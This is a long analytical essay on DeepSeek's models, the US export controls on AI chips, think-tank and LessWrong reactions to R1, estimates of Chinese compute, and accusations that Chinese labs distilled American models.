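Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published his colleagues' first reactions on 31 January 2025. One colleague, Michael Horowitz, wrote that first-mover advantages "for this generation of AI models may be limited". He had said the same in 2018, with the same caution about applying it to more advanced systems. He thought export controls "generally just buy you time" to extend a lead through investment.

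Horowitz based this conclusion on DeepSeek's ability to build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones. DeepSeek had also solved many engineering problems itself. This strengthens his conclusion, because a leader has even less protection if a follower can manage without its help.

Rush Doshi, another CFR fellow, described two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had secretly relied on more chips than it could admit to, and that controls would matter more as AI needed more computing power. The "hypers" thought DeepSeek had got around the controls through ingenuity, smuggling or both, so the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken them. He suspected that DeepSeek had benefited from loopholes that the government could close, in which case the right response might be to tighten the controls.

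Two commentaries from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, came to opposite conclusions. Tobias Feakin argued in *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025) that the company had upended an American strategy based on controlling chips, because frontier AI no longer depended exclusively on advanced chips and massive computing power. Huw Roberts replied to such claims in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like* (2025), and saw no turning point. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800 chips bought before the United States banned their sale in October 2023, so the stricter rules might not yet have had their full effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named access to chips as the company's biggest problem.

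Roberts had the better argument about the controls. R1 showed that the original 2022 rules had left China a very useful chip, but it was almost no evidence about a ban that took effect after DeepSeek had its hardware. Feakin also weakened his own case by noting that American companies were already studying DeepSeek's methods. If both sides can use the same methods, the side with more chips still has an advantage. He also argued that chips mattered less, yet suggested that the United States might need to restrict simpler ones too.

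Roberts did think China could surprise the United States in other ways, either by using cheap models more widely in its economy or by succeeding with a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. The first possibility resembles Kai-Fu Lee's old argument about implementation. Neither RUSI author compared his verdict with an earlier forecast of his own, so it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek changed their minds. Feakin wrote that few people had expected China to adapt so quickly, and Roberts said that sceptics had learnt not to dismiss China.

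### The argument over chip controls

The most direct criticism of the controls was Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall. It argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently than their well-supplied American rivals, so the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. It therefore recommended that the United States invest more at home and rely less on hindering its competitors.

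This was a new argument for an existing position. Brookings said the controls had two weaknesses even before DeepSeek: a black market in banned chips and the ease of renting computing power in other countries. Those weaknesses are in tension with the new argument, because the more easily Chinese companies could get banned chips, the less scarcity there was to inspire them. DeepSeek wrote software specifically to get around the H800's slow links, so scarcity clearly influenced what its engineers worked on. But showing that scarcity sped up Chinese AI as a whole would require knowing what the same engineers would have achieved with better chips.

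A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). It accepted that necessity had made DeepSeek inventive, but observed that nobody thought Meta or OpenAI would do better by giving up 90% of their computing power. It also rejected the reasoning behind the fall in Nvidia's shares, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to make cars go ten times as far on the same amount of petrol, oil reserves would have become more valuable. Nvidia's later sales fit that comparison much better than they fit the investors' fears.

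The foundation was plainly repeating an earlier view, and the title of its piece shows how hard that view was to disprove. It apparently took a strong Chinese model as evidence that the United States needed more controls, though a weak one would also have supported its view by suggesting that the controls were working. But the foundation also made a testable forecast. Because new chips take two or three years to develop and deliver, it expected the October 2023 ban to start to matter once China's stockpiles aged and American companies moved on to better hardware. America's lead in AI hardware would then become "clear and compounding". On that schedule, the effect should have been visible by late 2026. Amodei, whose essay defending the controls appeared the same week, also expected them to matter more later.

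The Foundation for American Innovation made a second forecast that contradicted some of its allies. It expected hundreds or thousands of open models as good as those of 2024 to appear whatever governments did, and concluded that rules on releasing such models would probably fail. It thus expected competitors to catch up quickly with existing models, but the United States to keep a lasting advantage in the next ones.

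Gregory Allen changed his mind more than any of the other writers. In October 2022 he had presented export controls as a way to shut China out of the future of AI. In a CSIS paper published on 7 March 2025, and reported in Lim's *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* (2025), he wrote that the American lead had "narrowed significantly" and that it was unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two "even with extremely ...". He called DeepSeek's innovations real and some of them "genuinely new".

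His policy advice hardly changed. He still thought controls might be the best way to keep a narrow lead, partly because China's chip industry had no good substitute for foreign manufacturing equipment. He cited unnamed industry sources who said that only about 20% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, were usable. But he alleged that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which processors are made, from TSMC in Taiwan. He thought Huawei and DeepSeek had "a credible path" to a cluster of a million Chinese AI chips, whereas in 2022 he had mostly worried about Chinese companies smuggling in small surpluses from data centres abroad.

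Allen's "year or two" departed less from earlier views. Jeffrey Ding had put China one to two years behind, according to Astral Codex Ten's *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, and thought even this understated the gap. Raimondo had spoken of "a couple years" in 2023. Both were estimates of America's lead at the time, while Allen used a similar figure as the upper limit on its future lead. R1 had followed o1-preview by only four months, so the lead could grow considerably again without exceeding his limit.

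### A quarrel on LessWrong

Many people on the forum LessWrong think advanced AI could kill everyone, and some of them want governments to pause its development. Members also pride themselves on Bayesian updating, which means changing one's confidence in a belief in proportion to the evidence. In 2025 a new contributor, a self-described game theorist, accused them of failing to do this. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* listed confident statements by well-known figures and argued that they had consistently underestimated China. The contributor suspected that many people had supported a pause because they believed only Western labs mattered, and asked why nobody was reconsidering.

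Several of the people on the list, or their defenders, replied that the author had misread them. They were right in some cases and wrong in others.

The journalist Garrison Lovely had the strongest complaint. The list included his article on the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI. Lovely had written that the commission's report contained no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, and had added, "I'm not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI." DeepSeek had not proved him wrong, because a good model from a private Chinese company doesn't change what evidence the report contained.

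Lovely did change his mind about China's interest in an AI race. He had publicised Gwern's comment that China had none and would catch up a few years later, but he admitted that this part "doesn't hold up as well". He still saw no sign of a Chinese national AGI programme, but thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and "changed the landscape a lot". When his critic asked what would persuade him that China was racing, he suggested the government gathering a large share of the country's computing power into national projects. The critic replied that this was quibbling over words, because China had "obviously caught up". But a country can catch up without a national programme, and R1 matched o1 only after OpenAI had announced o3.

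The critic had a stronger case against a user called Eva_B, quoting her as saying that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the United States to develop AGI. But the critic cut her original sentence, in *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist* (2023), before the words "primarily via scaling Large Language Models", which made her claim look broader than it was.

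The rest of her essay held up less well. She predicted that either Chinese language models would stay weak, or someone would release a powerful one that broke the censorship rules and the government would shut it down. DeepSeek released a powerful one, and the state-run China Daily called it "a historic moment", as Adam Segal of CFR reported in Froman's collection. Eva_B had reasoned that the Party could never accept a model it couldn't fully control, but evidently it could accept one that it controlled fairly well.

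She was closer to the truth about chips. She noticed that Chinese companies could still buy the H800, so the controls were having little effect in 2023. She also thought the chip's slow links would stop China from training models much larger than those that already existed. V3 didn't contradict her on size, because it took less training compute than GPT-4. But she was wrong to call the constraint on size "a hard limit on Chinese innovation potential", since DeepSeek got a better model than GPT-4 from a smaller training run.

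Her readers had objected at the time. One said China had built many of the world's largest supercomputers with larger numbers of inferior chips, and expected Beijing to carry on alone if the United States stopped racing. The community had not been unanimous in 2023, even if the sceptics of Chinese AI were better known. The critic acknowledged this by adding a shorter list of people who had predicted well or kept an open mind.

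Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, was on the list for saying on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". He replied that he had said it two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that he thinks aloud and often changes his views. He compared the criticism to mocking someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, because there was one by 2008.

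The comparison doesn't quite work, because a recession today is a fact about the present, while a risk concerns what may happen later. Leahy had therefore made a very confident forecast. Yet he also wrote that the world had become worse and that his more recent interviews reflected this. In later replies to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, the critic repeatedly demanded to know whether Leahy had updated his view, got no answer and declared that he had not. Another user pointed out that he obviously had. A third agreed that the original claim had turned out wrong, but thought that pestering people would never get them to admit it.

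The forecast that the critic listed as anonymous came from *China-AI forecasts* by NathanBarnard (2024), who thought it "very unlikely" that China could mount a meaningful challenge in the race for transformative AI without political reforms, such as a stronger rule of law. R1 makes this forecast look too confident, but it could still turn out to be true because no one had built transformative AI by early 2025.

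Gwern also came up in the replies. His record is mixed, though the critic simply declared him wrong. Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024) set out an "extreme bear case" for the sake of argument, and he admitted that he didn't believe all of it strongly and knew no Mandarin. It predicted that Chinese labs would "catch up to any given achievement" but stay about six months behind, because the leaders would always have moved on. R1's relation to o1 and o3 fits this well. Gwern had also mentioned DeepSeek, as a maker of very cheap models that were good for only some things.

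Unusually, Gwern had also set dates for checking the argument. The first check, six months later in May 2025, was where the latest research result that everybody wanted to imitate had come from. R1 was by then a reasonable candidate for that result, which counts against the bear case, although R1 itself followed o1. The second check, in November 2025, was whether the world's best AI data centre was in China, and the third, in May 2026, was whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks.

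### How far people changed their minds

The critic's complaint that people hardly updated is also partly true of the think tanks. Horowitz, Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation each took DeepSeek as support for what they already believed. Some people did update. Allen put a limit on the American lead, Lovely gave up part of Gwern's account, and one LessWrong user who had assumed that DeepSeek was "just doing distilling of OpenAI" came to accept that China had many excellent researchers. Investors changed their minds fastest, and in hindsight they overreacted.

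This small group chose to comment in public, so it can't show what most people did. It is also a poor sample of unguarded opinion. Brookings, the Foundation for American Innovation and CFR all published within five days of the market fall, when it was quickest to apply an existing view. Allen published almost six weeks after the fall.

Horowitz and the Foundation for American Innovation had little reason to revise their views, which had already allowed for a model like R1. Horowitz had expected commercial AI to spread quickly, and the Foundation considered R1's efficiency well within what informed observers expected. People who had said that China was years behind, or that the Party would never tolerate a powerful chatbot, did need to revise their views.

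Even Allen, whose views changed most, raised his estimate of China's abilities but still wanted chip controls. A policy often depends on something that R1 didn't test, so keeping it was not necessarily stubborn. One user told the critic that people had been wrong about how far behind China was, but that China's refusal to join a pause was still only the critic's theory. R1 showed what a Chinese company could build, but not whether Beijing would sign an agreement or what Chinese labs would manage once their H800s were out of date.

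## The chips behind the models and the effect of export controls

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on H800 chips, which the United States had barred Nvidia from selling to China a year earlier. Critics took the model as proof that the export controls had failed, while supporters replied that the controls had hardly begun to work. Judging between these views requires knowing which chips DeepSeek could legally buy, which it actually had, and how Chinese labs fared as the rules tightened.

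### What DeepSeek could legally buy

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought Nvidia's A100 chips legally, before export controls covered them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by the middle of 2022, when they were the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many. The October 2022 rule ended sales of the A100 to China and blocked its successor, the H100, from the start, but still allowed sales of the H800.

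A year later the government changed the definition of a restricted chip to include the H800. The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the earlier restrictions in place, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it owned and could also buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the new limits. Amodei noted that the H20 was less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them, and thought the government should ban it too.

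In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that the government reversed the decision in July. By August, Beijing was warning Chinese companies against buying the chip.

Late in 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved H100. Under the formal rule, issued in January 2026, officials consider each application instead of refusing by default, and sales are subject to a 25% tariff and a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment. But the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese government told customs officers to block H200s at the border and told companies to buy Chinese chips. If the officers obeyed, very few H200s can have reached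 China legally.

These rules all covered the sale and shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia's best chips in a data centre abroad, as long as a foreign company owned the centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way in Southeast Asia, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*, which drew on a Financial Times report of November 2025. Ten months earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation had asked Congress to end the practice.

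In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever those companies were located (BIS, 2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, traces this requirement to November 2023. The requirement covered only the supply of chips, but a rule on renting them took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to arrangements larger than about 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

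| Date | Change in the American rules | Nvidia chips DeepSeek could then legally obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | None yet | A100 |
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts the H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Restricts the H20 | None of the above without a licence |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case | H20, and the H200 with a licence |
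| November 2026 | Requires a licence for large rentals abroad | As before, but only small rentals without a licence |

DeepSeek could lawfully keep any chips it had bought before each change to the export controls. The US government also decided not to put the company on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, so DeepSeek faced the same rules as other Chinese firms.

### What DeepSeek had

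In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Two years later, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked onto the Chinese internet. In them, Liang called computing power the biggest constraint and said the United States was ahead in resources rather than know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

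By then money was also a problem. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, while China's most advanced had tens of billions. DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

The minutes also include a count of DeepSeek's chips. Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, and that most had arrived in the previous two months. Before those deliveries, it would have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. This doesn't fit SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate of 50,000 chips, of which about 10,000 were H100s, 10,000 were H800s and most of the rest would have been H20s.

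SemiAnalysis and Liang could both have given their figures honestly. SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and an H20 is only a fraction as useful as an H100 for training. But the H100s and H800s in its count would alone come to 20,000, twice what Liang's account allows for the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis may have guessed too high, or many of the chips may never have been available to DeepSeek. Liang may also have understated how many chips he had, since he was raising money from investors to buy more.

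This matters for the accusation that DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Amodei reasoned that any H100s the company had must have been smuggled, since the United States had never allowed their sale to China. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The accusation therefore depends on SemiAnalysis's count of H100s, which Liang's figures make less likely. Smuggling also isn't needed to explain V3 and R1. Their final training runs used 2,048 and 512 H800s respectively, and according to the Financial Times report summarised by ZDNet Korea, DeepSeek trained its models in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had bought before the ban.

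There is better evidence for a later period. In the minutes, Liang says that rival companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the minutes as genuine. Bloomberg's reporters, Fan and Li (2026), more cautiously call the comments that went viral "widely attributed" to Liang. They also report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round a few days afterwards. A company would be less likely to do that if the comments were made up, but the suspension doesn't confirm that every line is accurate. In the remark about chips, Liang doesn't give a number, name a supplier or specify whose rules the chips broke, and Beijing had its own objections to Nvidia's products at the time.

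Chip smuggling into China in general is better documented than smuggling by DeepSeek. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered the country between April and July 2025. At $20,000 each, the price Amodei used, that would be 50,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged more.

### Three readings of V3 and R1

Tobias Feakin of RUSI took DeepSeek's models to mean that the export controls had failed, because a strong model no longer needed the best chips. If he was right, Chinese labs should have kept pace as the rules tightened, and losing a source of chips should hardly have affected their release dates.

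The Foundation for American Innovation thought the controls had not yet taken effect. Nvidia had only just begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and Chinese firms could still make up for older chips by clever engineering or by paying more for electricity. On this view, American firms would pull ahead in computing power from about 2025, while Chinese labs would run short and delay their models, especially those that had just lost a supplier.

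Brookings argued that the controls had provoked DeepSeek's efficiency. If so, labs short of chips should have found savings that well-supplied labs missed, and those savings should have been large enough to make up for the missing hardware. China should also have learned to make its own advanced chips sooner than it would have without the controls.

The controls could have had several of these effects at once. Even their defenders disagreed about how much they had driven DeepSeek's innovations. The foundation accepted that the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek's engineers to look for tricks. Amodei said the controls were not the main reason for the innovations, because DeepSeek had not been much more constrained than American companies. He guessed that 50,000 chips was between a third and a half of what a major American lab had. Liang's 2024 complaint is hard to reconcile with this, unless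 he was thinking about the larger models he wanted to build next.

### Amodei's millions of chips

Amodei based his own case for the controls on a forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought the question that mattered was whether China would too.

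If China could get millions of chips, there would be a "bipolar world" in which both countries had such AI. He didn't expect this to be stable, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, there would be a "unipolar world" in which only the United States and its allies had the technology, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China.

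Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop the smuggling of a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. The trade that Mint described is consistent with that. But his essay discussed chips that China might import or make, not chips that Chinese companies might rent in Malaysia, which can train models just as well without anyone smuggling them.

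### The successor to R1

DeepSeek's next reasoning model, R2, was the first chance to see whether chip shortages were slowing the company down. People expected it in 2025, but DeepSeek didn't release it that year. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported in August that the company had tried and failed to train its new model on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. Huawei sent engineers to help, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but DeepSeek struggled to complete a training run even with them on site. The engineers had more success getting the chips to run a finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without a serious fault.

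Mint cited a different explanation from The Information. DeepSeek reportedly held back its model to avoid the embarrassment Moonshot had just faced with Kimi K2. Moonshot had released that model with too few chips to run it quickly, and had apologised to users for the slowness.

Both explanations come from anonymous sources, and both involve a shortage of good chips, which favours the view that the controls had begun to have an effect. The Huawei story is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips, and it lost time partly because the Chinese government wanted it to use Huawei's instead, although Beijing might not have pushed so hard without the American controls.

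DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. In the technical report, it acknowledged that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. V3.2 used a new method, sparse attention, to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but by DeepSeek's own account such savings had not been enough to close the gap. This explanation is more credible than a general excuse for a weak model would be, because it concerns a specific fault in a good model, and more computing power is the obvious remedy.

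V4 followed in 2026. Before its launch, The Information reported that it would run on Huawei's newest chips, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them to offer the model to their customers. The price of the chip, the Ascend 950PR, rose by 20% in a few weeks. This was progress for Huawei, but running models on its chips had already gone fairly well in 2025. Liang expressed only cautious optimism about training to his investors, who asked more questions about it than about anything else.

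According to a summary of the minutes in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that the software and tools around Chinese chips were no longer the problem and that the bottleneck was now how many chips the factories could make. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* attributes to him an estimate that a model on the scale of the largest American ones would take about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, about 8% of the 200,000.

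### How large the gap became

Chinese researchers had been open about the shortage for some time. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He said the American labs were spending it on research into the next generation of models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to meet daily demand from customers. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he and the other speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, and one called even that "highly optimistic". Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought a Chinese company could be the leader in that period.

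According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two small Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. The largest Chinese companies have more to spend. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, compared with roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, according to Chan's testimony to a congressional committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

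| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power in 2025, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu together | Over 10 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of American and Chinese labs, January 2026 | 10 to 100 times | Lin, quoted by eWeek |
| Computing power of American leaders and DeepSeek, mid-2026 | 20 times | Liang, quoted by 凤凰网科技 |
| Active parameters of the largest models, mid-2026 | About 10 times | Liang, quoted by Yicai Global |
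| Computing power of the chips produced in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | Over 25 times | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's figures are about as large as those given by conference speakers and founders seeking funding, who, unlike Epoch AI, have reasons to stress how little they have.

It is less clear whether the gap has grown. Amodei predicted that it would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. If DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as an American lab in January 2025 and a twentieth as much computing power in mid-2026, he was right. But the January 2025 estimate relies on the disputed figure of 50,000 chips. If DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000, American labs were already more than ten times ahead when R1 came out, and the gap has perhaps doubled since. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap between the United States and China had not changed much, but thought that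 American construction would probably widen it.

Either version supports Amodei's broader forecast. Huawei hoped to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon planned 500,000 of its own. Epoch AI rates Huawei's best chip at about half an H100, a 2022 chip, so China's computing power would be well below that of the leading chips even if its chip count could approach the millions. If Huawei met its target, its output for the year would equal about 375,000 H100s, divided among several customers. In hardware, the end of 2026 looks much more like Amodei's unipolar world than his bipolar one.

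But he gave the controls too much of the credit. Chan attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to a lack of capital as well as to the controls, and Liang's remark about his funding suggests the same. Even without controls, DeepSeek would have needed tens of billions of dollars to buy a million chips.

### The delays of late 2026

The rule on overseas rentals was a better test than any earlier rule because it affected some Chinese labs far more than others. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers overseas providers, while DeepSeek and Zhipu had been working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), named Alibaba and Moonshot among the most exposed labs.

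Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would have been due around January 2027. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the interval to a year or more, which might delay K4 until mid-2027. The person said China did not have enough capacity to replace what Moonshot would lose. Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and was looking for computing power in Europe.

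Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was due in November 2026 and didn't arrive. The dates don't fit well with headlines that connected the delay to the new rule, which took effect only on 19 November and let data centres that already had Chinese customers wait until 17 February 2027 for a licence. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay so far partly on American labs' new defences against distillation, and thought the rule might push the release back to early 2027 or later.

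By early December 2026, the rental rule had led to a cancelled contract and forecasts of delay, but no late model could clearly be blamed on it. The forecasts came from anonymous insiders at firms that want the rule dropped. K4's release date will show whether they were right. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases K4 early in 2027, that will support Feakin. A delay until the summer would support those who said the controls would matter later, especially if labs with chips in China stayed on schedule.

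The episode has already weakened one version of the claim that the controls failed, Feakin's view that frontier AI had become less dependent on advanced chips. Moonshot depended on them so heavily that it rented them abroad, and its own people expected that losing them would double the time between models. The evidence does support a different version, which is that until November 2026 the rules didn't keep Chinese companies away from American chips. Chan, at Brookings, the think tank that had sharply criticised the controls in 2025, told Congress that they had slowed Chinese AI in the near term. He thought Chinese labs had stayed close behind through some mixture of efficiency, smuggling, overseas rental and distillation.

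### Did scarcity make DeepSeek inventive?

Nobody can rerun 2023 with the same engineers and as many chips as they wanted, but there are some rough substitutes for that experiment.

One way to test whether a shortage of chips made DeepSeek's engineers inventive is to look at other Chinese firms, which worked under the same rules. If scarcity had this effect, the firms with the fewest chips should have been the most inventive. But DeepSeek came from one of only five companies in China that had 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and its poorer rivals mostly copied the design of Meta's Llama, according to an interviewer who spoke to Liang in 2024. Liang estimated in July 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the computing power they needed, and less efficient use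 of data doubled it again. The controls had been in place for 21 months by then, and scarcity had not yet made Chinese AI in general efficient.

Another substitute is to look at firms that had plenty of chips, only some of which made savings like DeepSeek's. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and used 11 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which fits the idea that abundance makes people wasteful. But leading American labs were reportedly training in 8 bits before V3 appeared, and Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers have since been working together on 4-bit formats. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which were never short of chips, produced the transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning model.

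Savings at a rich company are also harder to see. Amodei wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds improvements that cut the cost of a given result, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes by 2 and very occasionally by 10. The labs then spend the savings on better models. If a lab with a small, fixed stock of chips finds the same improvement, it gets a good model from a cheap training run. Outsiders who compare the cost of training runs will therefore think the poorer lab is more inventive, even if both made the same discovery.

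DeepSeek's software for the H800's slow links was clearly a response to scarcity, but scarcity is a less certain explanation for multi-head latent attention. According to Liang, a young researcher thought of it after reviewing how attention methods had evolved. DeepSeek lets its researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose, and that freedom could explain the idea at least as well as American export controls do. However, Liang also said he wanted new designs in order to get more out of limited resources.

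The broadest evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply. Chinese developers also responded more strongly than Americans to US policy announcements by making their own copies of open language-model software. Jin and colleagues rightly present this as an association, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere wanted to study. ChatGPT's release is a somewhat weaker explanation for the responses to later policy announcements.

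Chip shortages may also have encouraged Chinese companies to give their models away. Mint suggested that a lab without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let foreign hosts with Nvidia hardware run the model. In 2024, Liang gave other reasons for openness, including respect and the satisfaction of seeing others build on the work.

The controls probably pushed Chinese engineers towards saving computing power, but it is much less likely that they made Chinese AI better than it would have been with more chips. Epoch AI considered whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might out-invent them. Such labs can test fewer ideas, because most of a lab's computing power goes on experiments, though Epoch AI granted that they have more reason to try unusual designs, since a failed experiment sets a frontier lab back more. The V3.2 report and Moonshot's search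 for chips abroad also suggest that a shortage of chips holds labs back.

Brookings' other prediction, about Chinese hardware, has been more accurate so far. According to Chan's testimony, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, while Chinese companies had 41% in 2025. He says the controls pushed the government into a nationwide effort to make every part of the supply chain at home. Beijing had wanted this since at least 2014, and part of the new market share came from orders to buy Chinese chips rather than from better chips. But Huawei's customers, who had no reason to help fix its software when they could buy from Nvidia, now have one.

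Huawei's chips remain far behind Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei also depends on high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor), and Chinese factories can't yet make enough of it. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

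## The distillation accusations and how far imitation carries

Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, yet their models have stayed within months of the best. One explanation is distillation, in which they train on the answers of American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people who knew how Chinese developers worked disagreed, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

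Distillation is legal and common, and American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China. The dispute is about whose model a lab learns from and how it got access.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI said it had seen "indications" that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. OpenAI told Reuters that it was still reviewing the matter, as Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators the same day, "I do not believe that DeepSeek was done all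 above board." DeepSeek didn't reply to reporters.

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Gibney's article about the paper reported that DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's base model was trained on the open web, including any text there that other companies' models had generated.

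That denial is narrow, but the known facts about R1 support it. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek had little of it to copy, and R1-Zero roughly matched o1 at maths without training on any written examples of reasoning. The evidence on V3 is less clear, because it could have learned from GPT-4o's ordinary answers, as SemiAnalysis suspected.

Some people try to infer whose outputs a model was trained on by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that the results could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch is unsure how strong this evidence is, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Models could also resemble each other without any developer intending it, since the web is full of chatbot text.

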